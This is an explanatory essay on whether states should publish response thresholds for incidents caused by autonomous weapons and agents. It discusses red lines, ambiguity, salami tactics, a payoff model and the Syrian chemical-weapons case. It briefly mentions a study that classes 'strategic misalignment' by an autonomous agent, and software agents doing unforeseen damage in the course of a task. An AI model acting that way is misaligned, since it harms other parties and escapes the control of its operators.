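# Should states publish how they will respond to incidents caused by autonomous systems?

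## What a state can publish, and why autonomous systems make it harder

Governments sometimes announce in advance how they will respond if another state attacks them, enters their territory or harms their citizens. These public statements are called declaratory policy. The best-known examples concern nuclear weapons, but governments have also made such statements about cyber attacks and, more recently, drones. A newer question is whether they should do the same for autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that, once started, choose some of their actions without a person deciding each one. Supporters expect a clear warning to prevent attacks and misunderstandings, while opponents expect rivals to use it to work out what they can do without consequences.

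Most of the terms used here can be explained with an invented case. State A patrols a disputed stretch of sea with armed uncrewed boats. (An uncrewed system is any vehicle with nobody aboard, whether a person steers it remotely or it steers itself.) One night a boat on autonomous patrol turns towards a patrol ship belonging to state B, does not answer the radio, and rams the ship, injuring two of B's sailors. A's defence ministry expresses regret and says the navigation software failed.

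This is an incident, meaning an event in which such a system harms, endangers or intrudes on another state, whether by design, error or malfunction. B first has to establish who caused the incident and whether they meant to, which is called attribution. The boat carries A's markings, so it is easy to tell who caused the incident but harder to tell whether A intended it. Suppose B had announced a year earlier that it would sink any uncrewed boat coming within 500 metres of its ships. That distance would be a threshold, or red line, the point at which a state says it will respond, or others believe it will. If B had said only that it would protect its sailors, and deliberately left open when or how, it would have chosen strategic ambiguity.

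Either choice can go wrong. If B draws the line at 500 metres, A can probe it by sending boats to 510 metres every night. Probing means acting at or just below a threshold to gain something or to learn where it lies. A can also use salami tactics, a series of small steps each too minor to provoke a response, such as trailing B's ship one month and crowding a harbour entrance the next. If a boat with a broken rudder drifts to 400 metres during peace talks, B has to sink it or lose credibility. This is a commitment trap, where the announced threat no longer serves the state that made it.

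Without a published line, A may do something it considers routine but B considers grave, and the dispute grows from there. This is inadvertent escalation. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, distinguish it from accidental escalation, in which a state never meant to commit the act. The boat incident could involve both if a fault caused the ramming and A then sent out another boat without realising how seriously B had taken it.

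### Autonomous, or only uncrewed

For weapons, the definitions are fairly settled. *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention, so the user may not know the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. Sari (2026) quotes nearly the same wording from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive classes remotely operated armed drones separately, as semi-autonomous (Human Rights Watch, 2023). The broader definition above also covers a boat that chooses its course but not its targets, and programs that have no vehicle.

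Weapons have had some autonomy for decades. Sari points to the Phalanx, a gun that defends warships against incoming missiles. It has been in service since 1980 and runs the whole sequence, from searching for targets to checking whether they were destroyed, without operator input. Autonomy also comes in degrees. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish supervised autonomy, where a person watches the system at work, from full autonomy, where nobody watches it for a time. An observer on B's ship cannot see which applies to the boat alongside, and the boat may switch between them during the day.

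Most recorded incidents between states involve remotely steered vehicles. The clearest exceptions come from the war in Ukraine. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut about two years earlier, and three civilian deaths in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Both happened during the war, so neither forced a government at peace to decide how to respond to an incident caused by an autonomous system.

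Much of the evidence on how states respond is therefore drawn by analogy from remotely piloted drones. The analogy is good where the effect depends on having no crew aboard. It is weaker on intent, because a remotely piloted drone has a pilot who either did or did not give the command. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) reports that Erik Lin-Greenberg, an MIT political scientist who studies drones and crises, counts the effect of greater autonomy among the field's unanswered questions.

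### Five kinds of incident

Incidents can be sorted by cause:

- A stray. An aircraft loses its control link or its satellite signal and crosses a border. Nobody need be hurt for this to matter: CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), from a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security, warns that such a crossing can heighten suspicion and inflame public opinion.
- A collision, as A describes the ramming.
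- A mistaken engagement, in which the system fires on something it should have left alone, perhaps a trawler that its software classed as a warship.
- A deliberate attack that the owner excuses as a malfunction.
- Harm by a software agent, a program that carries out a long task by itself. It might break into another state's networks on orders, or do damage in the course of a task in a way that nobody foresaw.

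There is already some systematic work on the software cases. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out criteria for deciding which AI incidents need international coordination, which merit only an alert and which need neither, and applies them to ten cases. State-sponsored espionage with AI assistance was classed as needing coordination, and a case of "strategic misalignment" by an autonomous agent as meriting an alert. A military targeting case was excluded at the second step, because the framework follows existing regulation in leaving military matters aside. A's boat would presumably be excluded at the same step.

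A list like this is hard for B to apply because it sorts incidents by cause, and B sees only their effects. From the deck of the patrol ship, a steering fault looks identical to an attack that is later excused as one. A policy of "we respond to attacks and forgive accidents" depends on knowing which of the two occurred, and that is the fact B is least able to establish on the night.

### What changes when nobody is aboard

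If A's boat had carried a crew, B could have hailed the captain and later demanded an inquiry or a court martial. Without a crew, CNAS argues, B cannot tell whether the act was a signal from A's leaders or an accident. CNAS rightly adds that crewed forces raise the same doubt, since soldiers also exceed their orders, but autonomy adds more ways for it to arise. A may have ordered the ramming, or the software may have malfunctioned. The software may also have worked as written but done something no commander would have wanted, because its rules did not fit the situation. Horowitz and colleagues also mention hacking, which would involve a third party.

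Even an honest owner may struggle to clear this up. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that when an AI system in a weapon causes an unintended catastrophe, its owner may be unable to explain it convincingly or guarantee that it will not happen again. A claim of malfunction is thus plausible whether or not it is true. If B accepts the excuse, a dishonest A can use it again, but if B rejects it, an honest A is punished for a software fault.

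The absence of a crew also lowers the stakes, at least for the side that loses the machine. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each 30 minutes to plan a response to a scenario in which a fictional state shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone, and three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. All three crewed-plane teams recommended military strikes, and none of the drone teams did.

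Seven teams is a small sample, and the players were not the politicians who would make the final decision. Still, one pair of real cases fits the finding. Russia publicly ignored Turkey's downing of a Russian drone in October 2015, but struck Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed jet the following month. In the invented incident, the finding suggests that A would stay fairly calm if B sank the boat. It doesn't suggest the same about B, whose injured sailors were aboard a crewed ship.

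Low stakes also encourage states to use drones. Dizikes reports that about 100 countries now have military drones, and Lin-Greenberg sees a moral hazard in leaders' willingness to send machines where they would not send people. If he is right, governments should expect more incidents, each less likely to start a war.

Speed is another problem. If B's ship carries its own automatic defences, the two systems can trade several moves before a duty officer picks up a telephone. CNAS points to financial markets, where even fairly simple algorithms have interacted in ways their owners did not expect. Autonomous vehicles can also be hard to recall. Some are made autonomous partly so that they can keep operating after losing contact, and a vehicle out of contact cannot receive an order to stop. A could sincerely call off its patrols while a second boat kept coming, and B would see only the second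 boat.

### What there is to publish

A response policy has at least five separable parts. Before the ramming, B might have published any of these:

| Part | What B might have said |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An uncrewed vessel comes within 500 metres of our ships and does not answer a radio call |
| Response | We will disable it and keep the wreck |
| Standard of proof | We will hold the owner responsible unless it hands over the control logs within 48 hours |
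| Who decides | The ship's captain may disable the vessel; only the cabinet may order anything further |
| Whom to call | A duty officer, at this number and on this radio channel, at any hour |

Most writing about red lines deals with the trigger and the response. Michaels (2025), in *Deterrence Warning Messages*, says a warning must name an unacceptable act and then attach either a threat, which states a consequence, or a caution, which only expresses opposition. He also quotes the analyst Bruno Tertrais, whose definition of red lines refers to an adversary's *deliberate* crossing of a threshold. If faulty software sends an autonomous boat across the threshold, the crossing is not deliberate, so a policy built on that definition would not cover it.

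The standard of proof fills that gap. The sample wording in the table puts the burden of proof on the owner, so B doesn't have to work out what A intended. The drawback is that B has committed itself to acting against A over some incidents that really were accidents. Naming a contact has by far the smallest drawback of the five, since it reveals nothing about what B would tolerate.

B can also choose, for each part, whether to make it public, tell A privately, keep it internal, or leave it undecided. Michaels notes that public threats tend to be more credible because the government stakes its prestige on them. Private threats can be more explicit and let the other side back down without appearing to give in. In December 2021 the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said he preferred to tell Russia directly about the consequences of invading Ukraine. An internal rule guides B's own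 forces but does not deter other states.

Michaels finds that vague official warnings often reflect governments that are unsure of their own red lines, though from outside this looks the same as deliberate ambiguity. He cites the historian Cyril Falls on Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, who could not tell Germany that Britain would fight for France because neither the government nor Parliament would have backed him.

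Autonomous defences leave less room for indecision. If B fits its ships with a gun that fires by itself, someone has to write down beforehand what it fires at, so B has a threshold in its code whether or not it has announced one. CNAS makes the general point that leaders who deploy autonomous systems in a crisis limit their own options by specifying actions in advance.

Declaratory policy also differs from war plans, which set out what a government's forces are preparing to do, and from rules of engagement, which tell them when they may use force. Governments keep both mostly secret. When the boat turns towards the patrol ship, B's captain has perhaps a minute and acts on the rules of engagement. The declaratory policy matters before that night, as a warning, and again the next morning, when the cabinet meets. It need not match the rules of engagement. B could announce a hard line while secretly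 ordering its captains to hold fire, or say nothing in public and let them decide when to fire. A would learn the captains' actual orders only by probing.

### No dedicated policy so far

As of December 2026, no government appears to have published a response policy specifically for incidents caused by autonomous systems, though this is hard to confirm because a general defence document could contain a relevant clause. The closest official texts instead cover what a state may itself build and use.

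Directive 3000.09 governs the US military's own weapons, so a foreign navy could not learn from it how Washington would respond if someone else's boat rammed an American ship. Its purpose clause, which CNAS (2023) reproduces, covers developing and using autonomous functions in weapons. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarises a requirement that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways.

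The British position, discussed in Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, is similar in scope. It calls systems that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement" unacceptable. The American effort described in Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* concerns norms for responsible military use, and the UN talks have the same focus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. They gave an expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and will decide its legal force afterwards.

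The closest thing to a response policy is a 2021 proposal from CNAS, which suggested that a state could declare that its autonomous ship "will fire back defensively" if fired on. CNAS reasoned that the result could be stable if every state did this and none of their systems fired first. The same paper proposed an agreement on autonomous incidents, possibly with a hotline, and offered all of these as ideas for further study. Such a declaration covers only what a state's own ship will do if attacked, not how a state will respond when another state's autonomous system fires first.

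## How a published threshold changes a rival's choice

When a public warning works, it changes what a rival decides before any incident. B's 500-metre line is worth publishing only if it leads A's planners to route next month's patrol boats further out. Guzansky (2013), in *Thin Red Lines*, compares a red line to a tripwire, which makes the rival expect worse consequences from a prohibited act. Deterrence theorists have argued since the 1950s about whether the rival needs to know exactly where the line is.

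### The case for a clear line

A rival that does not know what a state will fight for may start a war that neither side wanted. Benson, in *Constructing International Security*, lists the usual examples. Before July 1914, Britain had given France and Russia only a loose commitment. Weak promises to Czechoslovakia and Poland failed to deter Germany in 1938 and 1939. In 1990, the United States sent Iraq mixed signals about how it would respond to aggression on Iraq's southern border, and Iraq invaded Kuwait. Critics argue that a plain warning might have prevented these wars. Nobody can test that, and in 1914 the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, could not have given one.

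Clarity does not help if the rival thinks the threat is a bluff. Thomas Schelling, the American economist who wrote *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), started from the fact that carrying out a threat usually hurts the side that made it. Once A's boat has rammed the patrol ship, sinking the boat might start a war, so B might prefer to let the matter drop, and A knows this. Schelling's answer was for B to commit itself by visibly giving up, in advance, the option of doing nothing. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to believe that it will fight. In a passage that Benson quotes, Schelling wrote that any loophole the other side can see weakens the commitment and makes the threat less credible.

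In a 1997 article on signalling, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can make its commitments credible. It ties its hands when it does something that will hurt it only if it later backs down, such as making a promise on television. It sinks costs when it takes on an immediate expense that it bears whatever happens, such as moving troops. Publishing a threshold is nearly pure hand-tying, because the government loses almost nothing unless it ignores its own threshold. Fearon concluded that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, though at a higher risk of war, because a government that has tied its hands and is challenged anyway will probably fight.

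In Fearon's model, governments do not make partial commitments. A rival assumes that a government willing to fight would have committed itself fully to show it, and takes anything less as unwillingness. In practice governments often make partial commitments, which Fearon, according to Benson, regarded as a puzzle.

*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) analyzes both hand-tying and sunk costs. In one case, weak and strong defenders both tie their hands so tightly that backing down would be worse for them than fighting, and the challenger, expecting either to fight, stays away. Sunk costs are harder to use. The defender might prefer to incur them only when it is strong, but a weak defender gains by incurring them too, so the arrangement fails unless something binds the defender to it beforehand. Moving troops has an advantage over making a statement because it can change who would win.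 Slantchev's *Military Threats* treats military moves as both costly in themselves and able to alter the distribution of power.

### The case for keeping a rival guessing

A line that forbids one thing appears to permit everything short of it. This is the problem behind A's nightly patrols at 510 metres, and the title of Lebovic's *Red Lines and Green Lights* (2016) describes it. Guzansky adds that a rigid line lets the adversary determine when the deterring state will act. He thinks a vaguer line, which leaves open when, how strongly and in what way the state will respond, can also deter if it isn't a bluff.

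The standard example is a January 1950 speech in which Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, described an American "defensive perimeter" in the Pacific that ran from the Aleutians to the Philippines and left out South Korea. North Korea invaded six months later. The American Foreign Policy Council recounts that many people blamed Acheson, but historians disagree about how much the speech influenced the decision to invade.

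Ambiguity also lets the state decide how to respond when an incident happens. If the boat with the broken rudder drifts to 400 metres during peace talks, B can tow it home and avoid the commitment trap, a danger that nuclear strategists have studied most. This freedom may be smaller than it looks. The Modern War Institute's *The Corcyra Dilemma*, on the American position over Taiwan, argues that a challenge can change the value of the commitment it tests. A government that left the question open in order to stay out may find, once the attack comes, that staying out would do it more harm than it expected.

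Public threats can backfire in other ways. Three weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Altman and Powers (2022) warned in *When Redlines Fail* that a threat can provoke its target into resisting. They also pointed out that a threat gives a rival no reason to comply if the rival will be hurt whatever it does. They therefore opposed sanctioning Russia in advance and wanted the heaviest possible sanctions if it invaded and the lightest if it did not.

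Schelling also gave this side an argument. In a 1959 paper for the RAND Corporation, he described "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government may be unable to credibly threaten a major war over an island, but it can credibly warn that neither side may be able to control the quarrel if it goes on. He pictured two climbers roped together near a cliff edge. Neither would jump, but one can frighten the other by moving closer to the drop. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, applies the idea to Taiwan. A commentary in The Hill uses it to advise against calling anything a red line and, if a marker is needed, to recommend keeping it vague enough for the other side to back down without losing much face.

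Ordinary strategic ambiguity leaves a government in control of its own decision, whereas the danger in Schelling's climbing example is that nobody is fully in control. Automatic weapons can create this danger without anyone intending it. If B's ship carries a gun that fires by itself, A cannot be sure that B's cabinet will have any say when a boat reaches 400 metres.

### A worked example

The effect of a threshold on a rival's choice depends heavily on the size of the response, as a small calculation shows. Suppose A chooses the severity, x, of its next intrusion on a scale from 0 (stay in harbour) to 10 (ram the patrol ship), and gains x points from it. If x exceeds B's threshold, T, then B responds and A loses C points. A therefore ends up with x points if x is at or below T, and x − C points if x is above it.

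If the response imposes a loss of C = 12 on A, that loss exceeds the most A could gain. If C = 8, the loss is smaller than A's gain from a full-scale intrusion.

If B publishes T = 5, A can take 5 points safely. Taking 10 would leave A with 10 − 8 = 2 points in one case and 10 − 12 = −2 in the other. Both are less than 5, so A stops at exactly 5 in either case, which is equivalent to patrolling at 510 metres every night.

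Suppose B now hides the threshold completely, and A thinks every value from 0 to 10 is equally likely. An intrusion of severity x then has an x/10 chance of triggering a response, so A's expected payoff is x − C·x/10. If C = 12, the payoff is −0.2x, which falls as x rises, so A stays in harbour. If C = 8, it is +0.2x, which rises with x, so A goes to 10.

Finally, suppose A knows only that T lies between 4 and 6. Any severity up to 4 is safe. Above that, each extra point of severity gains A 1 point but raises the chance of a response by 50 percentage points, an expected loss of 4 or 6 points. A therefore stops at 4. The table adds two wider ranges.

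| What A knows about the threshold | Severity A picks if C = 8 | Severity A picks if C = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Between 4 and 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Between 3 and 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Between 1 and 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 10 | 10 | 0 |

A slightly vague threshold works better here than an exact one, because A stays at the bottom of the range. A very vague threshold gives either the best result in the table or the worst. With C = 8, A can always get 2 points by going to 10 and accepting the punishment, so it respects a range only while the bottom of that range is worth more than 2. If B widens the range from 2.1–7.9 to 1.9–8.1, A jumps from 2.1 to 10, and B then has to respond as well, because the threshold is almost certainly below 10.

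B would need to know C to judge how far it can safely go, and C is A's own estimate of how much the response would hurt. If B is unsure whether C is 8 or 12, it does better to publish the range from 3 to 7 than to stay silent. With the range, A goes to 3 in either case, while with silence A goes to 10 if C is 8 and to 0 if C is 12. B can't count on A's caution either. Even if A always assumes that any intrusion will trigger a response, with C = 8 it still does best by going to 10, because if it's going to face a response anyway, it may as well take the full gain.

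Richard Craswell and John Calfee studied the same problem in law in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), asking how people behave when they cannot tell exactly what conduct a court will punish. The chance of escaping punishment weakens deterrence, but extra care makes punishment less likely, which gives people a reason to be cautious. People tend to do more than the law requires when the uncertainty is modest, but may do less when it is large. The same reasoning applies to military responses, including the point that a vague rule needs a heavy penalty to be an effective deterrent.

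The example makes two simplifications that favour secrecy. First, it runs only once. If A can come back every night, it can start at severity 1 and increase the severity until B responds, and then it knows roughly where the threshold is. Second, the example treats T as a fixed number that B knows. Nigel Gould-Davies, in an article reposted by Almendron, argues that Russia has no such red lines over Ukraine, only a changing set of options and perceptions of their risks and benefits, which Western governments can influence. If B is like that, its threshold may have moved since A last tested it.

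### When the machine misses its mark

So far A has got exactly the severity it intended, which is unrealistic for an autonomous boat. Suppose instead that the actual severity is equally likely to fall anywhere within 1 point of the intended severity, and that B has published T = 5.

If A aims at 4, the worst outcome is 5, which is still allowed. If it aims at 5, half of its missions land above the threshold, and its average payoff is 5 − C/2. That is 1 point when C = 8 and −1 when C = 12, compared with a safe 4. An owner that knows its machine's errors therefore aims at 4. The arithmetic is the same for a perfect machine facing a threshold somewhere between 4 and 6, so the machine's error has the same effect as a blurred threshold.

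An owner that trusts its machine aims at 5 and provokes a response half the time. Worse, the owner believes it has kept to the published limit, so B's response looks like an unprovoked attack, while B sees a rival that crosses the line on half its missions. A published distance is safest when both sides have a realistic idea of how accurately the boats steer. The owner may not have one if its boats are working in waters or weather they were not tested in.

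Rare, gross failures are different because the threat cannot make them milder. It can only give A a reason to test the boats better or keep them at home. Suppose one boat in ten runs wild and does damage of severity 10, whatever A intended, and gains A nothing. A still aims the other nine at severity 5. With C = 8, its average payoff is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 8 = 3.7, so A keeps sending boats and accepts an occasional punishment. With these numbers, C would have to exceed 45 before A kept the boats at home.

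B also makes mistakes. It may take a harmless approach for an attack, and it faces the harder question, familiar from cyber attacks, of who was responsible. Suppose it wrongly responds to half of the intrusions that stay below the line. With C = 8, A gains an average of 5 − 4 = 1 point by stopping at 5 and 10 − 8 = 2 points by going to 10, so it no longer has a reason to hold back, as Altman and Powers would predict. With C = 12, A would lose points on average either way, so it stays in harbour. That may please B, but it also ends any legitimate patrols.

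*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models this trade-off for alliances, whose members decide together whether to retaliate. It counts both "true" retaliations and "false" ones against states that had done nothing, and the voting rule helps determine how often each happens. Attacking is worthwhile when the chance of retaliation is below the attacker's gain divided by the sum of its gain and its loss. If the attacker would gain 5 from an attack and lose 15 from retaliation, attacking is worthwhile whenever that chance is below 5/20, or one in four. A rule that lets the alliance retaliate easily raises the chance above that figure, but it also leads to more false retaliations. The model assumes the alliance always follows its rules, so it does not cover members bending them in a crisis.

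### How rivals get round a clear line

Unlike A in the example, which stops at the line, real rivals look for a way past it. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) studied crises as a contest between a challenger that takes things without asking and a defender that tries to stop it by drawing red lines. He defines a fait accompli as a limited gain that a state imposes without permission, hoping that its adversary will give way rather than escalate. He compares this to a robber who grabs a wallet, instead of shooting the victim or demanding it at gunpoint, and bets that the victim won't fight to get it back.

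Altman identifies four weaknesses that make a red line vulnerable to this. B's line could have any of them.

- It may be arbitrary. Nothing about 500 metres makes it more natural than 450, so A can cross it and argue that little has changed. A coastline or a border is harder to argue with.
- It may be imprecise. In 2021 the US special envoy for Iran, Robert Malley, said that Washington would not "sit idly by" if Iran's nuclear programme got "too close for comfort", as Brewer and Miller report in *A Redline for Iran?*. Iran had to guess what that meant.
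- It may be incomplete. A line about uncrewed boats leaves A free to send uncrewed submarines.
- It may be unverifiable. If B's radar cannot measure 500 metres reliably in bad weather, A can cross on stormy nights and deny it.

These weaknesses seem to matter in practice. Altman collected every land grab since 1918 and found that two-thirds targeted a geographical gray area, either an ambiguous border or an island between two states' main territories. Such grabs were also less likely to start a war. In a later presentation, *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018), Altman counted 36 island seizures since 1918. Only the Falklands seizure led to war, and no third party fired a shot to defend the victim. A critique in War on the Rocks cautions that most of the cases involve small islands, rugged and thinly populated land or covert infiltration in mountains, so they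 may be a poor guide to an attack on something a great power values. This objection is weaker for drones and robot boats, because states already use them in remote places where the stakes are small.

A patient rival can also take a permitted amount many times over. A limit of 5 per incident allows 60 in a year of monthly incidents, unless B adds small incidents together. Richard Maass gives the fullest account of the method in *Salami Tactics*. His model has two stages. A state decides whether to make a small change on the ground, and its rival decides whether to accept it or retaliate. The rival should accept when retaliation would cost more than the influence it expects to save, both now and later. Maass draws out five conditions that make the tactic attractive:

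- retaliation would be costly for the rival;
- the rival is unlikely to be able to reverse the change;
- the change is cheap to make;
- the rival does not much fear that more will follow;
- the state itself expects further gains.

The third and fourth conditions suit autonomous systems particularly well, since no crew die when a boat is lost and its owner can blame a malfunction each time. Schelling had human trespassers in mind when he described this manoeuvre. In a line that Maass quotes, he wrote that a state tests a commitment by trespassing and, if it meets resistance, "pretending the trespass was inadvertent or unauthorized". A state using soldiers had to blame a patrol's map-reading or an undisciplined officer, and it could do that only so often.

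Maass illustrates the conditions with the American annexation of Florida in the 1810s and Russia's interventions in Georgia and Ukraine, but two cases chosen to illustrate a model cannot establish how often it holds. He advises defenders to arrange matters so that the aggressor must decide whether to escalate. Altman similarly concludes that a clear declaratory policy "is no panacea" and that tripwires are often better. By a tripwire he means troops stationed where an aggressor could not advance without attacking them, as in West Berlin during the Cold War. He admits that deploying them can itself be a provocation.

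If B built a tripwire out of uncrewed boats, it would probably be weak. A tripwire works because killing soldiers makes it hard for their government to do nothing, and in Lin-Greenberg's wargame none of the teams that had lost only a drone recommended a military strike.

### When an ally is listening too

One answer to Fearon's puzzle about partial commitments concerns the ally rather than the rival. If a state's promise to defend an ally is firm enough to deter a rival, it may also encourage the ally to take risks. Economists call this moral hazard, as when insurance makes drivers careless.

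Benson's main example is the Quemoy crisis of 1954, when Mao Zedong's forces began shelling a small island held by the Chinese Nationalists, a few miles from the mainland. The Eisenhower administration signed a treaty to defend Taiwan, the Pescadores and "such other territories as may be determined by ...". That wording left it unclear whether the United States would defend the small islands. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called this "deterrence by uncertainty". A firm promise might have allowed the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, to provoke a clash near the islands and draw the United States into a war on the mainland. Skirmishes around the islands were frequent, and Washington would have struggled to tell who had started one.

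Of 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats to an ally, Benson counts only 46 as ambiguous. Another 74 promised help no matter what, and 139 promised it only if an outsider started the fighting. A conditional promise guards against moral hazard only if the defender can see who started the fighting. In Benson's account, the choice between promises therefore depends partly on how well the defender can observe the hostilities that lead to war. By that reasoning, autonomous systems push a defender towards ambiguity. If B's larger ally had promised to retaliate for any ramming by A's boats, a reckless captain in B's navy might steer into one, and the ally would have trouble finding out that the captain had caused the collision.

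*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* goes further and identifies conditions in which ambiguity is the strongest deterrent. In its model of American policy on Taiwan, China attacks if the United States stays neutral, but Taiwan spends less on its own defence if the United States promises protection. The United States can instead leave its intentions ambiguous in the sense introduced by Daniel Ellsberg, who noticed that people dislike unknown odds more than known ones. Most would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture.

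If the United States announced a 50 per cent chance that it would intervene in a war over Taiwan, it would half-deter China and half-reassure Taiwan. If the odds are unknown, a cautious government plans for the outcome that would hurt it most. So China behaves as if the United States would fight, and Taiwan arms itself as if it would get no American help.

This works only while the guarantor is sufficiently stronger than its competitor. In the model, once China is about as powerful as the United States and can offer its own guarantees, the United States makes a firm promise to keep Taiwan from changing sides and loses some deterrence by doing so. The result also requires China and Taiwan to be pessimistic about what the United States will do. If each believes what it wants to believe, China expects the United States to stay out and Taiwan expects it to intervene, which is the worst combination.

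In another model, an ally's confidence can help deter an attack. *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* treats an alliance as an insurance policy, in which moral hazard makes the insured ally readier to fight. Attacking that ally becomes less attractive, and the partners can divide what they save by avoiding a war.

A state that gives up ambiguity has to spell out its commitment in detail. The Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan* concludes that Washington would have to define what triggers a response, especially for blockades and actions short of war, specify the response it was promising, and attach conditions that discourage Taiwan from recklessness.

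### Syria, 2012 to 2018

President Barack Obama drew the best-known red line of recent decades on 20 August 2012, in the second year of Syria's civil war, when a reporter asked what might lead him to use force there. He said that a red line would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilised", and that this would change his calculus. *Red Lines for War* (2015) presents the remark as an attempt to show that his resolve was genuine, whereas Erdem, in *The trouble with red lines*, calls it off-the-cuff.

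Obama's warning did not specify what quantity "a whole bunch" meant or what he would do if his calculus changed. DW's *Political 'red lines'* notes that leaving the consequences vague is common, and Obama may have wanted the freedom to choose his response. The Syrian government's first chemical attacks were below whatever the line was. In June 2013 the White House announced that President Bashar al-Assad's forces had used small amounts of sarin, a nerve agent, several times, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people. The United States promised the rebels more military support but did not attack.

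On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs. The American government put the number at 1,429. The attack plainly crossed Obama's red line. He announced that he had decided on strikes and then asked Congress to approve them, two days after the British Parliament had voted against taking part. Congress never held the vote. Russia proposed instead that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans them, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014.

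Critics thought the threat had been exposed as a bluff. Senator John McCain said the red line was "apparently written in disappearing ink". The theory of tying hands assumes that a leader who backs down loses support at home, but polls that September showed more Americans against strikes than for them, so Obama stood to lose support by carrying out the threat. World Politics Review's *Without Consensus, U.S. Red Lines Can't Force Action*, published as the first reports of sarin came in, argued that red lines work best where a commitment to act already exists. The United States had no treaty with anyone in Syria. Still, Syria gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals under the threat of an attack that never came, which is more than a few days of bombing would have destroyed.

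Assad then turned to chlorine, an industrial chemical that Syria did not have to surrender, although the convention forbids its use as a weapon. From April 2014, government helicopters dropped barrels of it on rebel-held towns. International investigators confirmed several of the attacks, but the United States did not strike. In Altman's terms, the line had become incomplete in practice, regardless of what Obama's words had covered. Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, counted 336 chemical attacks in the war up to early 2019. They attributed about 98 per cent to the government and dated roughly 90 per cent to after August 2013.

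Donald Trump, who took office in January 2017, announced no threshold beforehand. On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and three days later American ships fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase the aircraft had flown from. Chlorine attacks continued. On 7 April 2018 chlorine killed more than 40 people in a single building in Douma, near Damascus, and a week later the United States, Britain and France fired about 105 missiles at three sites linked to the chemical programme. An observer would have had trouble inferring a rule from these events. The United States had not struck after the 2013 sarin attack, and chlorine attacks had gone on for four years before one led to a strike. The number of visible deaths predicts the strikes of 2017 and 2018 better than the choice of chemical does.

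France had been more explicit. President Emmanuel Macron declared in May 2017 that any use of chemical weapons would meet an immediate French response. After reports of chlorine attacks, he said in February 2018 that France would strike if it had proof of use against civilians, but that its services had not yet established such use. His original declaration had a clear trigger but no standard of proof, so he had to supply one afterwards. Russia could also veto any authorisation in the UN Security Council, so none of the three governments had one when they struck. *Crossing the Red Line* argues that existing legal rules make such lines of questionable strategic value for reasons like these.

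In the worked example's terms, C was low. The strikes damaged one airbase and three other sites, avoided Russian forces and did not affect the course of the war, while gas helped an army short of infantry clear districts it could not storm. A clearer threshold would not have raised C. Russia's air force had been fighting on Assad's side since September 2015, which made heavier retaliation dangerous. This fits Maass's condition that retaliation be costly.

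Confirmed attacks became rare after April 2018. The missiles may have contributed, but the rebels in Douma surrendered within days of the gas attack, before the missiles landed, and by that summer the government had retaken most of the rebel areas where it had been using chlorine.

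## Nuclear doctrine: calculated ambiguity and Russia's clause on drones

Governments have more experience publishing thresholds for nuclear weapons than for anything else. Russia's published threshold has mentioned drones since November 2024. Less than seven months after that change, Ukraine used drones to attack the bombers that carry part of Russia's nuclear arsenal.

Nuclear declaratory policy takes three main forms. The simplest is a no-first-use pledge, in which a state promises to use nuclear weapons only if someone else uses them first. China has made this promise since 1964 and India since 2003, though India keeps an exception for chemical and biological attacks. The Soviet Union made it in 1982, and Russia dropped it in 1993. In *Believe It or Not*, Costlow (2021) examined these three pledges and a 1928 Soviet pledge on chemical weapons, looking for the benefits supporters expect,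 such as lower tension and less fear of a surprise attack. He found almost none, because rivals never fully believed the promises. China's and India's pledges should be the easiest to believe, since both countries kept small arsenals for decades and may have stored some warheads apart from their missiles, yet officials in each country doubt the other's pledge. Costlow can't show how tense those rivalries would have been without the pledges.

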